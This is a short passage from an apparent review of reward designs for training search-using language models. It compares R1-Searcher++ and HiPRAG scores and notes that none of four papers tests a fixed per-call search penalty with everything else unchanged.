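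The extra work these rewards require is justified only if they do better than a well-chosen fixed penalty per call. R1-Searcher++, which Wu and colleagues describe as discouraging searches based on their number, averaged 62.1% on their tests, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG's best model, but the two differ in more than the reward. None of the four papers trains its own model with a fixed penalty per call and everything else unchanged, which would settle the question.
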